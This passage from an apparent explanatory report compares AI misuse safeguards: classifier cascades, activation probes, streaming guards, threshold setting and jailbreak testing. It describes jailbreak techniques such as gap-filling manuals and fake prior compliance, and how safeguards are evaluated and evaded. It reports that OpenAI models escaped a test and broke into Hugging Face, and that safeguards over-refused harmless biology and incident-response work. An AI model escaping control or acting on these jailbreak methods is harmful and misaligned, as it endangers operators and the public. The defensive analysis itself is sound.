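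The clearest result is the drop in computation. According to the final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the last system needs 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which needs the most of the four. It needs about 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

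The figures for security are less certain because they rest on few discoveries. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got passing answers to all eight questions. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average. But if discoveries were independent, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the last system is safer than the cascade is weaker still, because at the cascade's rate the same number of attempts would produce fewer than two vulnerabilities on average.

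The evidence is better for reading the prompt and response together. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with the 18 to 19 expected at the rate for separate classifiers. But for the last two systems, Anthropic also gave attackers sample questions with grading checklists, raised the top reward, and replaced four of the eight questions. The extra help and money probably made these rounds a harder test of the systems, but the new questions could have been easier or harder to get answered.

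All these attacks concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the design would need separate testing against requests for help with cyberattacks.

The 0.073% refusal rate for separate classifiers and the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 were measured on different systems. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. They had also chosen thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 5% of single-message conversations from WildChat.

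The 0.073% comes from a later version that Anthropic rebuilt to cover all four kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues set its thresholds to stop only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and measured refusals during its first week on live traffic. Anthropic announced that the new system refused 87% less than the original (0.05% compared with 0.38%), but the reduction from the rebuilt version is just under a third. The last system's extra savings and any extra security came with slightly more refusals than the cascade produced.

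### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more, but its first check looks for a subject rather than for signs of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that scan every conversation for biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, some of them by reading the model's activations. If any classifier flags a conversation, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's list of threats, if one applies, and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

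Under this design, the reasoning model reviews a student's homework on viruses as well as a request from someone trying to grow one. The first check is harder to evade because an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intention. Recognising a subject is also easier than judging whether a question about it is dangerous. But the compute-heavy reasoning model then has to read a great deal of ordinary biology and programming. Anthropic's first check looks for harm directly, so it can dismiss most harmless biology questions with very little compute. If it wrongly dismisses a harmful question, nothing else in the system reads the exchange.

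A topic filter also depends on the danger being confined to a few subjects, as it is with biological weapons. It would do little against fraud or harassment, which can come up in a conversation about almost anything.

The two companies also reach the final decision differently. Anthropic adds the probe's score to the text classifier's, so a high score from either can decide the outcome. OpenAI relies on the reasoning model for the final decision, so a disguised harmful exchange gets through if that model misclassifies it as harmless, however high the first classifiers scored it.

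For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs a system that monitors the model's activations and pauses the response while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI trains and tunes these activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Anthropic's probe is also specific to one model, since its weights are fitted to that model's activations. A text classifier is much easier to reuse with a new model.

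OpenAI's published results are hard to compare with Anthropic's. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. These figures count refusals by the model as well as blocks by the monitor, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed. They also come from test questions, and the harmless questions in such tests are usually much more borderline than ordinary traffic.

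OpenAI introduced the activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. In the system card for those models, it reports that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that the new safeguards could get in the way of harmless users. Some of the blocked activity may have been harmless. Without knowing how many of the extra blocks were mistakes, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from a stricter filter.

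Four outside companies tested Astra's safeguards before its release. OpenAI showed them which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't see, so they could look for the weakest stage. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI also ran an automated search with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, so that each attack could be adjusted based on why the last one had failed. This search found new techniques for getting the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added measures against them.

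### Using an open guard model

A company without its own research team can download a guard model instead of building one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard needs only text, so it can guard a model from any supplier. The company can give it the prompt and response together, which addresses the main weakness of separate classifiers. Some other open guard models check only the prompt and would miss harm that appears in the response.

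Such a company often can't use a probe, because a probe needs the main model's activations and a company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only the text. It can still build a cascade by putting a small topic classifier in front of gpt-oss-safeguard, much as OpenAI does with its own reasoning model. If it runs an open model on its own machines, it can also train a probe on the activations.

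Attackers can also download an open guard model and test thousands of disguised requests on their own copy, where nobody reviews the attempts or bans their account. They can then send the successful ones to a company's live service. The company can make this harder by keeping its policy private and adding a classifier it trained itself, because a request that fools the public model must then also fool one that attackers can't download and test.

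## Checking a response while it is being written

Chat products show an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier that waits for the complete answer can flag harmful text only after the user has seen it. The company could hold the answer back until the check is done, but then the user has to wait. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to complete. If the company instead holds back one sentence at a time, the user waits half a second for a 25-token first sentence, and the rest of the answer follows at normal speed as long as the checks keep up.

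Checking every token involves almost no waiting, but the classifier has to judge fragments. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If the classifier stops the answer there, it may cut off a chemistry lesson, but if it waits, it may let the procedure through. Classifiers built for checking unfinished answers, often called streaming guards, judge each token, each sentence or the likely continuation of the answer.

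### Judging each token

HaloGuard 2.0 is a small open model that reads the prompt and the response so far and estimates the probability of harm at every new token. It stops the response if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold catches short answers that are harmful almost at once, and the lower one catches answers that become harmful gradually. Requiring two tokens in a row at the lower threshold keeps one stray score from ending a harmless answer.

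To learn when to stop an answer, a guard needs examples that mark where the harm begins. Most public datasets label only the whole answer, which creates the same problem with innocent openings that Anthropic had to solve for its probe. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a guard that reads the main model's activations. With whole-answer labels, the guard wrongly stopped 137 harmless answers in one test set and missed 10 harmful ones. Gradually replacing those labels with the guard's own estimates of where the risk rose cut false stops to 38 but raised misses to 31. That is a good trade for everyday topics, but perhaps not for topics as dangerous as nerve agents.

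ADTGuard checks each token before the user sees it, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token. A 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. HaloGuard takes about 24 milliseconds to return a verdict for each conversation. Its average of 0.37 milliseconds per token is much lower because one chip checks 64 conversations together. At 50 tokens a second, a new token arrives every 20 milliseconds, so HaloGuard would fall slightly behind unless its operators sped it up.

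### Judging each sentence before release

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. Their system works on larger pieces of text:

1. The model writes into a buffer that the user can't see.
2. At each punctuation mark, SentGuard reads the user's question and the answer so far, and labels the answer safe, uncertain or unsafe.
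3. The model meanwhile writes the next piece into the buffer.
4. If the label is safe, the user sees the finished piece. If it is unsafe, the system stops the answer and the piece never appears. In the main tests, "uncertain" also counted as a stop.

The pieces average about ten tokens and are usually shorter than a sentence, because the text is split at commas as well as full stops. Checking a piece takes 36 milliseconds. A model writing 50 tokens a second takes 200 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so the result is ready well before the model finishes the next piece.

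Yu and colleagues simulated the delay for answers of 160 tokens. At speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, SentGuard added 36 milliseconds, the time needed to check the last piece. Pausing the model for all 16 checks would have added 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote faster than the guard could check, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. These totals leave out the longer wait for the first words, which would appear after roughly a quarter of a second at 50 tokens a second.

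On five sets of labelled answers, SentGuard stopped an average of 90.5% of the harmful ones within their first two pieces, or about 20 tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open token-level guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, averaged 69.6%. However, one of the five sets came from the collection that Yu and colleagues built to train SentGuard. On the other four, SentGuard averaged 90.7% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 77.8%, and they wrongly stopped about the same share of harmless answers (8.1% and 8.5%).

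When SentGuard was trained only on complete answers, it stopped 61.3% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, a public test set, within two pieces. Adding partial answers to its training raised this to 88.7%. A guard built for complete text may therefore react late when it is run on partial answers.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. It is meant to give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must", even though that fragment contains no instructions yet.

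To create its training data, the researchers cut answers off partway and had four language models write four continuations each. An existing guard then scored each of the 16 completed answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The average became the score that StreamGuard had to learn for the fragment:

target = (sum of the 16 scores) ÷ 16

For example, if 12 of 16 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if most continuations are harmless, even when the original answer turned harmful. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier made a similar prediction, but it learned only from how each training answer actually ended.

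In use, StreamGuard predicts the score directly, without generating continuations. Each decision takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the size of the guard. Even the slowest version could just keep up with a model that took 9.8 milliseconds to generate each token.

Kavumba and colleagues tested how quickly guards stop harmful answers, using 813 examples with the first harmful sentence marked. The largest StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of them by the end of that sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. On XSTest, which includes harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions, the two guards wrongly stopped 4.5% and 4.6% of the harmless answers, respectively.

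This timing test is lenient because a stop at the last word of the harmful sentence counts as on time. In 91% of the answers, the harmful sentence was the first one, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful after several paragraphs, where prediction should help most.

Training StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average made it more cautious. It then stopped 95.1% of the harmful answers on time, but false stops on XSTest rose to 6.8%. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% on time when the continuations came from a single Llama model, and 85.9% when they came from a single Qwen model.

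### Reasoning before the verdict

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard that reasons before its verdict with ResponseGuard, which gives a score directly. The reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, and ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds. In 10 seconds, the model in the invented example would write another 500 tokens.

The reasoning guard's extra time did not make it more accurate on complete answers. Its F1 was 76.6, compared with 77.3 for ResponseGuard. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls both when a guard misses harm and when it raises false alarms.) When Na had the reasoning guard reason again about the same text, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases. Na takes this as a sign that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already reached, but a guard that reasoned well would also keep reaching the same verdict.

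Because ResponseGuard is fast, Na could run it after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which is far too many for a public chat product. With the threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.56, it still stopped 94.3% of harmful answers, but Na doesn't report what share of harmless answers it interrupted at that setting.

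In *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a token-level guard checks the answer as it is written, and a second model is used only when the guard flags something. The second model predicts the rest of the answer, then reasons about whether the whole is harmful. The system stops the answer only if both find it harmful. For example, the guard might flag the word "overdose" in advice on preventing one, but the second model could find the advice harmless and let the answer continue.

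Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original token-level guard wrongly blocked 28.4% of them, and FreoStream blocked 7.2%. Further training of the token-level guard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 17.2% to 12.0%. Adding the second model raised it slightly, to 12.5%, presumably because that model sometimes overruled a correct stop.

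Reasoning therefore looks more useful for reviewing the few answers that a fast guard flags than for checking every sentence. In FreoStream, the main model keeps writing while the second model reasons, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much text reaches the user in the meantime. A company could hide that text until the verdict arrives, which would pause only the flagged answers.

### Why the results are hard to compare

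Three of these studies tested the same version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, with eight billion parameters, and got very different figures for it.

| Study | What counted as success | Success rate | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavumba and colleagues | Stopping a harmful answer by the end of its first harmful sentence | 89.9% | 4.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Stopping a harmful answer within its first two pieces | 69.6% | 9.3% |
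| Wang and colleagues | Preventing a jailbreak of GPT-4o from succeeding | 76.0% | 11.4% |

The studies used different answers and definitions, so StreamGuard's 92.6% doesn't show that it is better than SentGuard, which scored 90.5%. Even the ranking of two guards can change. When Wei and colleagues trained SentGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream further on the same data, SentGuard scored lower on all five of their test sets. They used F1, which doesn't measure how early a guard stops an answer. On two of the sets they also ran both guards every ten tokens, although SentGuard was designed to check text at punctuation marks. A company choosing between guards has to run them on the same answers and decide beforehand how late is too late to stop one.

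### Stopping too early or too late

A guard can stop a harmless answer because the prompt looked suspicious. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of HaloGuard did this routinely. When they gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers in its training data contained any safe text before the harm began, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt instead of the answer. It was therefore liable to cut off a refusal as readily as harmful instructions.

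Training the guard on more safe answers did not solve the problem. In one attempt, the researchers relabelled about 19,000 borderline answers as safe. This halved the rate of false stops, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. The researchers had more success when they paired every safe answer with a harmful one written by the same model for the same prompt. About half of these harmful answers began safely. The researchers trained a copy of the guard on the pairs and averaged its weights with those of the original.

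Across six test sets with 12,347 answers, false stops fell from 1,465 to 912 and the average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The final guard still missed 30.1% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest and stopped 27.0% of the harmless ones in another set, Aegis 2.0.

This tendency to judge the prompt also casts doubt on early-detection scores. A guard that flags the question will stop a harmful answer at its first word and receive the top score for speed. Harmless answers to alarming questions provide a partial check, and SentGuard wrongly stopped 4.6% of those in XSTest. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same question would be a stronger test.

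A guard can also stop a response too late, after the dangerous detail has appeared. A temperature or the name of a reagent takes only a few tokens. If a guard needs two suspicious tokens in a row to stop a response and the system doesn't hold text back, the user has already seen at least the first of them. SentGuard's buffer helps when the detail and the evidence of harm are in the same piece of buffered text. It helps less when a procedure begins with ordinary laboratory steps and only a later step reveals the product, because the user already has the earlier steps.

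Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a system can't withdraw text it has released. A chat app can replace a partial answer on the screen with a notice, but the user may have already read or copied it. A developer's program that receives the text may have already saved it. Deletion mainly protects people who weren't looking for the harmful content, such as someone who would be upset by a graphic description. It does little to stop someone who wanted harmful instructions.

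A company can therefore hold text back for longer on subjects where a few words could do serious damage, much as OpenAI pauses responses in higher-risk uses. Stopping a mild insult late does less harm, so the company may reasonably show that kind of text at once.

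## Setting the threshold and testing the system

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless work. Where to set it depends on how many wrong blocks the company is willing to accept, which can't be learned from the classifier. Anthropic decides on that number first, then sets the threshold to match.

### From an acceptable error rate to a score

The procedure has four steps:

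1. The company chooses the largest share of ordinary conversations that it is willing to block. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.1%.
2. It runs the classifier on a large set of ordinary conversations and ranks them by score. In a set of 100,000, 0.1% is 100 conversations, so the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score.
3. It runs the filter on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what the filter would have blocked, and moves the threshold if the share is wrong.
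4. It runs known attacks against the system at that threshold and counts how many get through.

The shadow deployment is needed because a company's own traffic differs from a public collection of chats such as WildChat. Two of Anthropic's systems, set to block 0.1% of WildChat conversations, blocked a smaller share of real traffic. A company that mainly serves research laboratories might block a larger share.

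Measuring a low error rate also takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 0.05%, a test on 5,000 conversations will produce two or three blocks on average, and could easily produce none or five. A test on 100,000 will produce about 50, usually between 36 and 64.

In a cascade, the first classifier's threshold can instead be based on how many known attacks it catches. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of stored attacks, then accepted the amount of ordinary traffic that this sent to the second classifier.

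### Why most blocks can be wrong

Most of the exchanges a filter blocks can be harmless, even if the filter is very accurate. In a hypothetical example, a company handles 100 million exchanges a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 50,000 | about 99,949,000 | 99,999,000 |

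share of blocks that are right = 950 ÷ (950 + 50,000) ≈ 2%

Harmful exchanges are so rare here that even a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges would barely change the 2% of flags that are correct, while halving the false alarms would nearly double that share, to 3.7%. If 1 in 1,000 exchanges were harmful, about two-thirds of the same filter's flags would be correct, so a company can't assume that another company's figure applies to its own product.

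In the example, about 98 of every 100 blocked users were wrongly blocked, so the company should expect most appeals to be justified. It still can't release every answer on appeal, because attackers would appeal too. Appeals are more useful for finding groups of harmless requests that the filter keeps blocking.

A single block is very weak grounds for closing an account. If the system wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 50 a day, or 1,500 a month, has about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm that month. Several blocks are better evidence, but a toxicology student can trigger the same mistake every day. Before banning anyone, the company needs to look at what the person was asking for.

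Human reviewers couldn't read all the blocked exchanges at a reasonable cost. At two minutes each, 50,950 exchanges would take about 1,700 hours, or a full working day for more than 200 people. A second automated check could shorten the queue. If it kept 95% of the harmful exchanges and only 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would get about 1,400 exchanges, 900 of them harmful. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

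The company in the example stops about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. That is reasonable if the blocks keep nerve-agent recipes from people who would use them, but not if they only prevent mild insults.

The 95% is the hardest of these numbers to measure in practice. The 50 missed exchanges are spread among almost 100 million allowed ones, so reviewers would have to read about two million allowed exchanges to find one miss. A shadow deployment doesn't help, because it records only what the filter flags. Companies therefore estimate their misses by attacking the system themselves or paying others to do so.

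### Measuring resistance to attack

The easiest test to run replays stored attacks and counts how many succeed. A company can repeat it after every change to the filter, using the same attacks each time. But the people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat an earlier system, and a real attacker would adjust after each block. The counting rule can also make the filter look more effective than it is. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even if some harmful text came before the flag. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

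Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, attempts involving chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Gemini. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success may answer only one question, so these rates don't show whether a universal jailbreak exists.

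Skilled testers adapt as they go, so the hours they need to find a weakness give some indication of how well a system resists adaptive attackers. In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers still broke every system they tried. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

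The time attackers need to find a vulnerability depends heavily on who they are and what tools they use. An hour of typing prompts by hand tests a system much less than an hour with a program that sends thousands. Comparing systems by time can also give a different result from comparing them by success rate. Attackers found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's exchange classifier and its two-stage cascade at almost the same rate per thousand attempts, but on average they needed less time to find one in the cascade.

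### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a leaderboard that compares companies by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe building the attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. One technique hides the request in a technical manual with gaps for the model to fill in. Another adds invented earlier messages in which the model has already complied.

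These techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical details, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful.

To avoid running every attack on every request, the researchers tested the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them in a subject, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

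| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, but more effectively, and didn't tailor the attacks to any model.

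The $58 and $278 are the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for a frugal attacker who wants only one and tries combinations one at a time, dropping weak ones after eight requests and testing promising ones on about 100. Finding a jailbreak for a given subject would cost this attacker $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves the ranking unchanged. These figures exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. Both estimates count only the fees for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

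In its full report, FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but its counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. A language model graded the answers, and when FAR.AI staff checked 600 of its verdicts, they found it had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and would not count as universal. They can't be spread quite so evenly, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI also wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject, which doesn't fit the full report's biology finding.

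The gap between developers is wide enough to remain despite these problems. It also limits how much one company's safeguards can achieve, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Some models outside the leaderboard are weaker still. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 98% to 100% of the time, and that an old public jailbreak still worked on it unchanged.

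### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI published a minimum standard along with the leaderboard. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered attack built from the 67 techniques can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. FAR.AI chose this level because several developers already meet it with publicly described methods. Its recommendations for the others include filtering prompts and responses, monitoring the model's activations and private reasoning, and testing attacks in combination.

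Failing the standard is strong evidence of poor safeguards, since competitors already stop the same attacks. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing is much weaker evidence of good safeguards. It suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

A buyer would also need to know how much harmless work each model blocks. The leaderboard tests models only on harmful requests, so blocking harmless ones doesn't lower a model's score. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was still blocking almost every biology question, so the model was bound to score well on biology attacks.

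### Finding no universal jailbreak

The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound based on the rule of three. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the share that would succeed could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An attacker drawing from the same pool should then expect to try at least about 330 attacks before one works, and FAR.AI converts this kind of estimate into dollars. Biology on Grok 4.5 has the same lower bound as every subject on Fable 5. The figure reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so models with the same bound could differ greatly in real strength.

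The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. SecurityWeek reported that an outside bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release. If attackers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one is still consistent with a rate of one every 330 hours. Once the model is public, 1,000 people who each try for an hour will together spend about as much time as the whole programme did.

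Attackers can also try approaches that the testers didn't. FAR.AI considers attacks that keep adapting to the model's answers particularly effective against the best-defended models, but it left them out because running them at scale would have been too expensive. It also tested only chat, so its results provide little evidence about hacking in which the model carries out a long task by itself. Changing who does the testing can matter too. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme broke the two-stage cascade that the programme's participants had not broken.

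A jailbreak that worked on 70% of FAR.AI's cyber requests would not count as universal, but a criminal would still find it very useful. A company that reports finding no universal jailbreak should therefore define the term, and also say who searched, for how long and with what tools.

### The cost of false positives

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands and exploit code.

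The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time the staff lost to blocked requests, so the incident shows that safeguards hindered the investigation but not that they made the damage worse. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident, and calls the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

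Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue's business depends on open models, but Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, made a related complaint. She told SecureWorld that no leading provider gave incident responders a verified way around the safeguards (*When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, 2026).

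Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked its work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, Fable 5 blocked work that Anthropic's policy allows, since the policy lists studying logs after an attack as benign.

Complaints about blocked security work continued after Anthropic narrowed its cyber rules. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude in November to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that could be fixed in one line, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. Anthropic lets people apply for an exemption, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. An open model confirmed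 the problem and helped fix it. Waiting several days would be even less practical for someone responding to an ongoing break-in.

Biology users at first had more reason to complain. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that in June 2026 one user gave 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of them about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology. They blocked none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the difference between subjects is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic has since revised the biology rules.

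Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's own launch figure that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both results can be true because most people never ask about biology, so a filter can make a model useless to a biology teacher while activating in few sessions overall.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block harmless work. At Fable 5's launch, it called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives afterwards. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats. In biology, Anthropic says it knowingly accepted many wrong blocks because misuse could be catastrophic, and it removed most of them in August. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident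 by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which doesn't help the next company that has a break-in.

Anthropic's argument is more convincing for biology than for attack logs. Blocking biology content can deny a weapon maker help they can't get elsewhere, while an intruder gains much less from a summary of an attack that has already happened. But a blanket exception for investigators would be easy to abuse, because anyone can paste exploit code into a log and ask the model to explain it.

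Companies could find more of these mistakes before launch by setting a separate limit on wrongly blocked exchanges for each kind of user. An overall limit can miss mistakes that affect small groups. If incident responders send 1 in every 100,000 exchanges, a filter could block all of their work and raise the overall rate of wrongful blocks by only 0.001 percentage points. Companies would see the problem at once if they tested the filter on one set of a few thousand real attack logs and another of school biology questions.

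## Choosing what happens when a request is blocked

How many wrong blocks a company can accept depends partly on what a blocked user gets instead. A biology teacher whose question is wrongly blocked loses little if a slightly weaker model answers it, but has to look elsewhere if the only reply is an error message. Companies can respond to a detection in several ways, and can combine them.

| Action | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
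|---|---|---|
| Refuse and give a reason | The user knows what to reword, or where to apply for access | An attacker learns the same thing |
| Stop the answer partway | It catches harm that the prompt didn't reveal | The user may have read the harmful part already |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Harmless users still get an answer | Attackers get one too |
| End the conversation | An attacker can't build on earlier messages | A harmless user loses the thread, and an attacker can start a new one |
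| Show crisis resources | A person at risk sees where to get help | It helps with few subjects, and can seem dismissive |
| Send to human review | A person can weigh the context | It usually comes too late to stop the exchange |
| Restrict the account | It stops someone who keeps trying | A mistake can cost the user all access |

### Matching the action to the risk

The right choice depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad a miss would be. With invented numbers, suppose a harmful answer does 1,000 units of damage if it comes from the strong model and 200 if it comes from the weaker one. A harmless user loses 10 units from a refusal and 2 from a weaker answer. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected costs are:

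answer normally: 1,000p

fall back: 200p + 2(1 − p)

refuse: 10(1 − p)

Answering normally is best when p is below about 0.25%, refusing is best above about 3.8%, and fallback is best in between. Without fallback, the company would start refusing at about 1%. Adding fallback therefore interrupts more people, but most of them only get a weaker answer. Fallback doesn't help if the weaker model's answer would do just as much damage.

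The threshold for showing crisis resources can be very low because a missed crisis could lead to a death. The system can show a helpline number next to a normal answer, so a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the user's time. Closing an account needs much stronger evidence, and human review is most useful for that decision.

Providers can also restrict accounts in milder ways. OpenAI's Astra model refuses a broader range of requests about hacking from users the company considers higher risk. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, Anthropic may let users whose accounts it has flagged for possible fraud appeal by proving their identity, instead of banning them immediately.

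OpenAI runs a separate monitor for actions the model takes without the user's authorisation. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. User review would be a poor response if the user were the suspected criminal, because they would simply approve the action.

### How fallback works in Claude Fable 5

Three subjects can trigger fallback in Fable 5 and its successors: offensive hacking techniques, dual-use biology and chemistry, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. At launch, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends those about biology, chemistry and model development to Opus 5, but still sends those about hacking to Opus 4.8, presumably because the older model is less useful to an attacker. The Opus models have their own safeguards, so they may block the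 request too.

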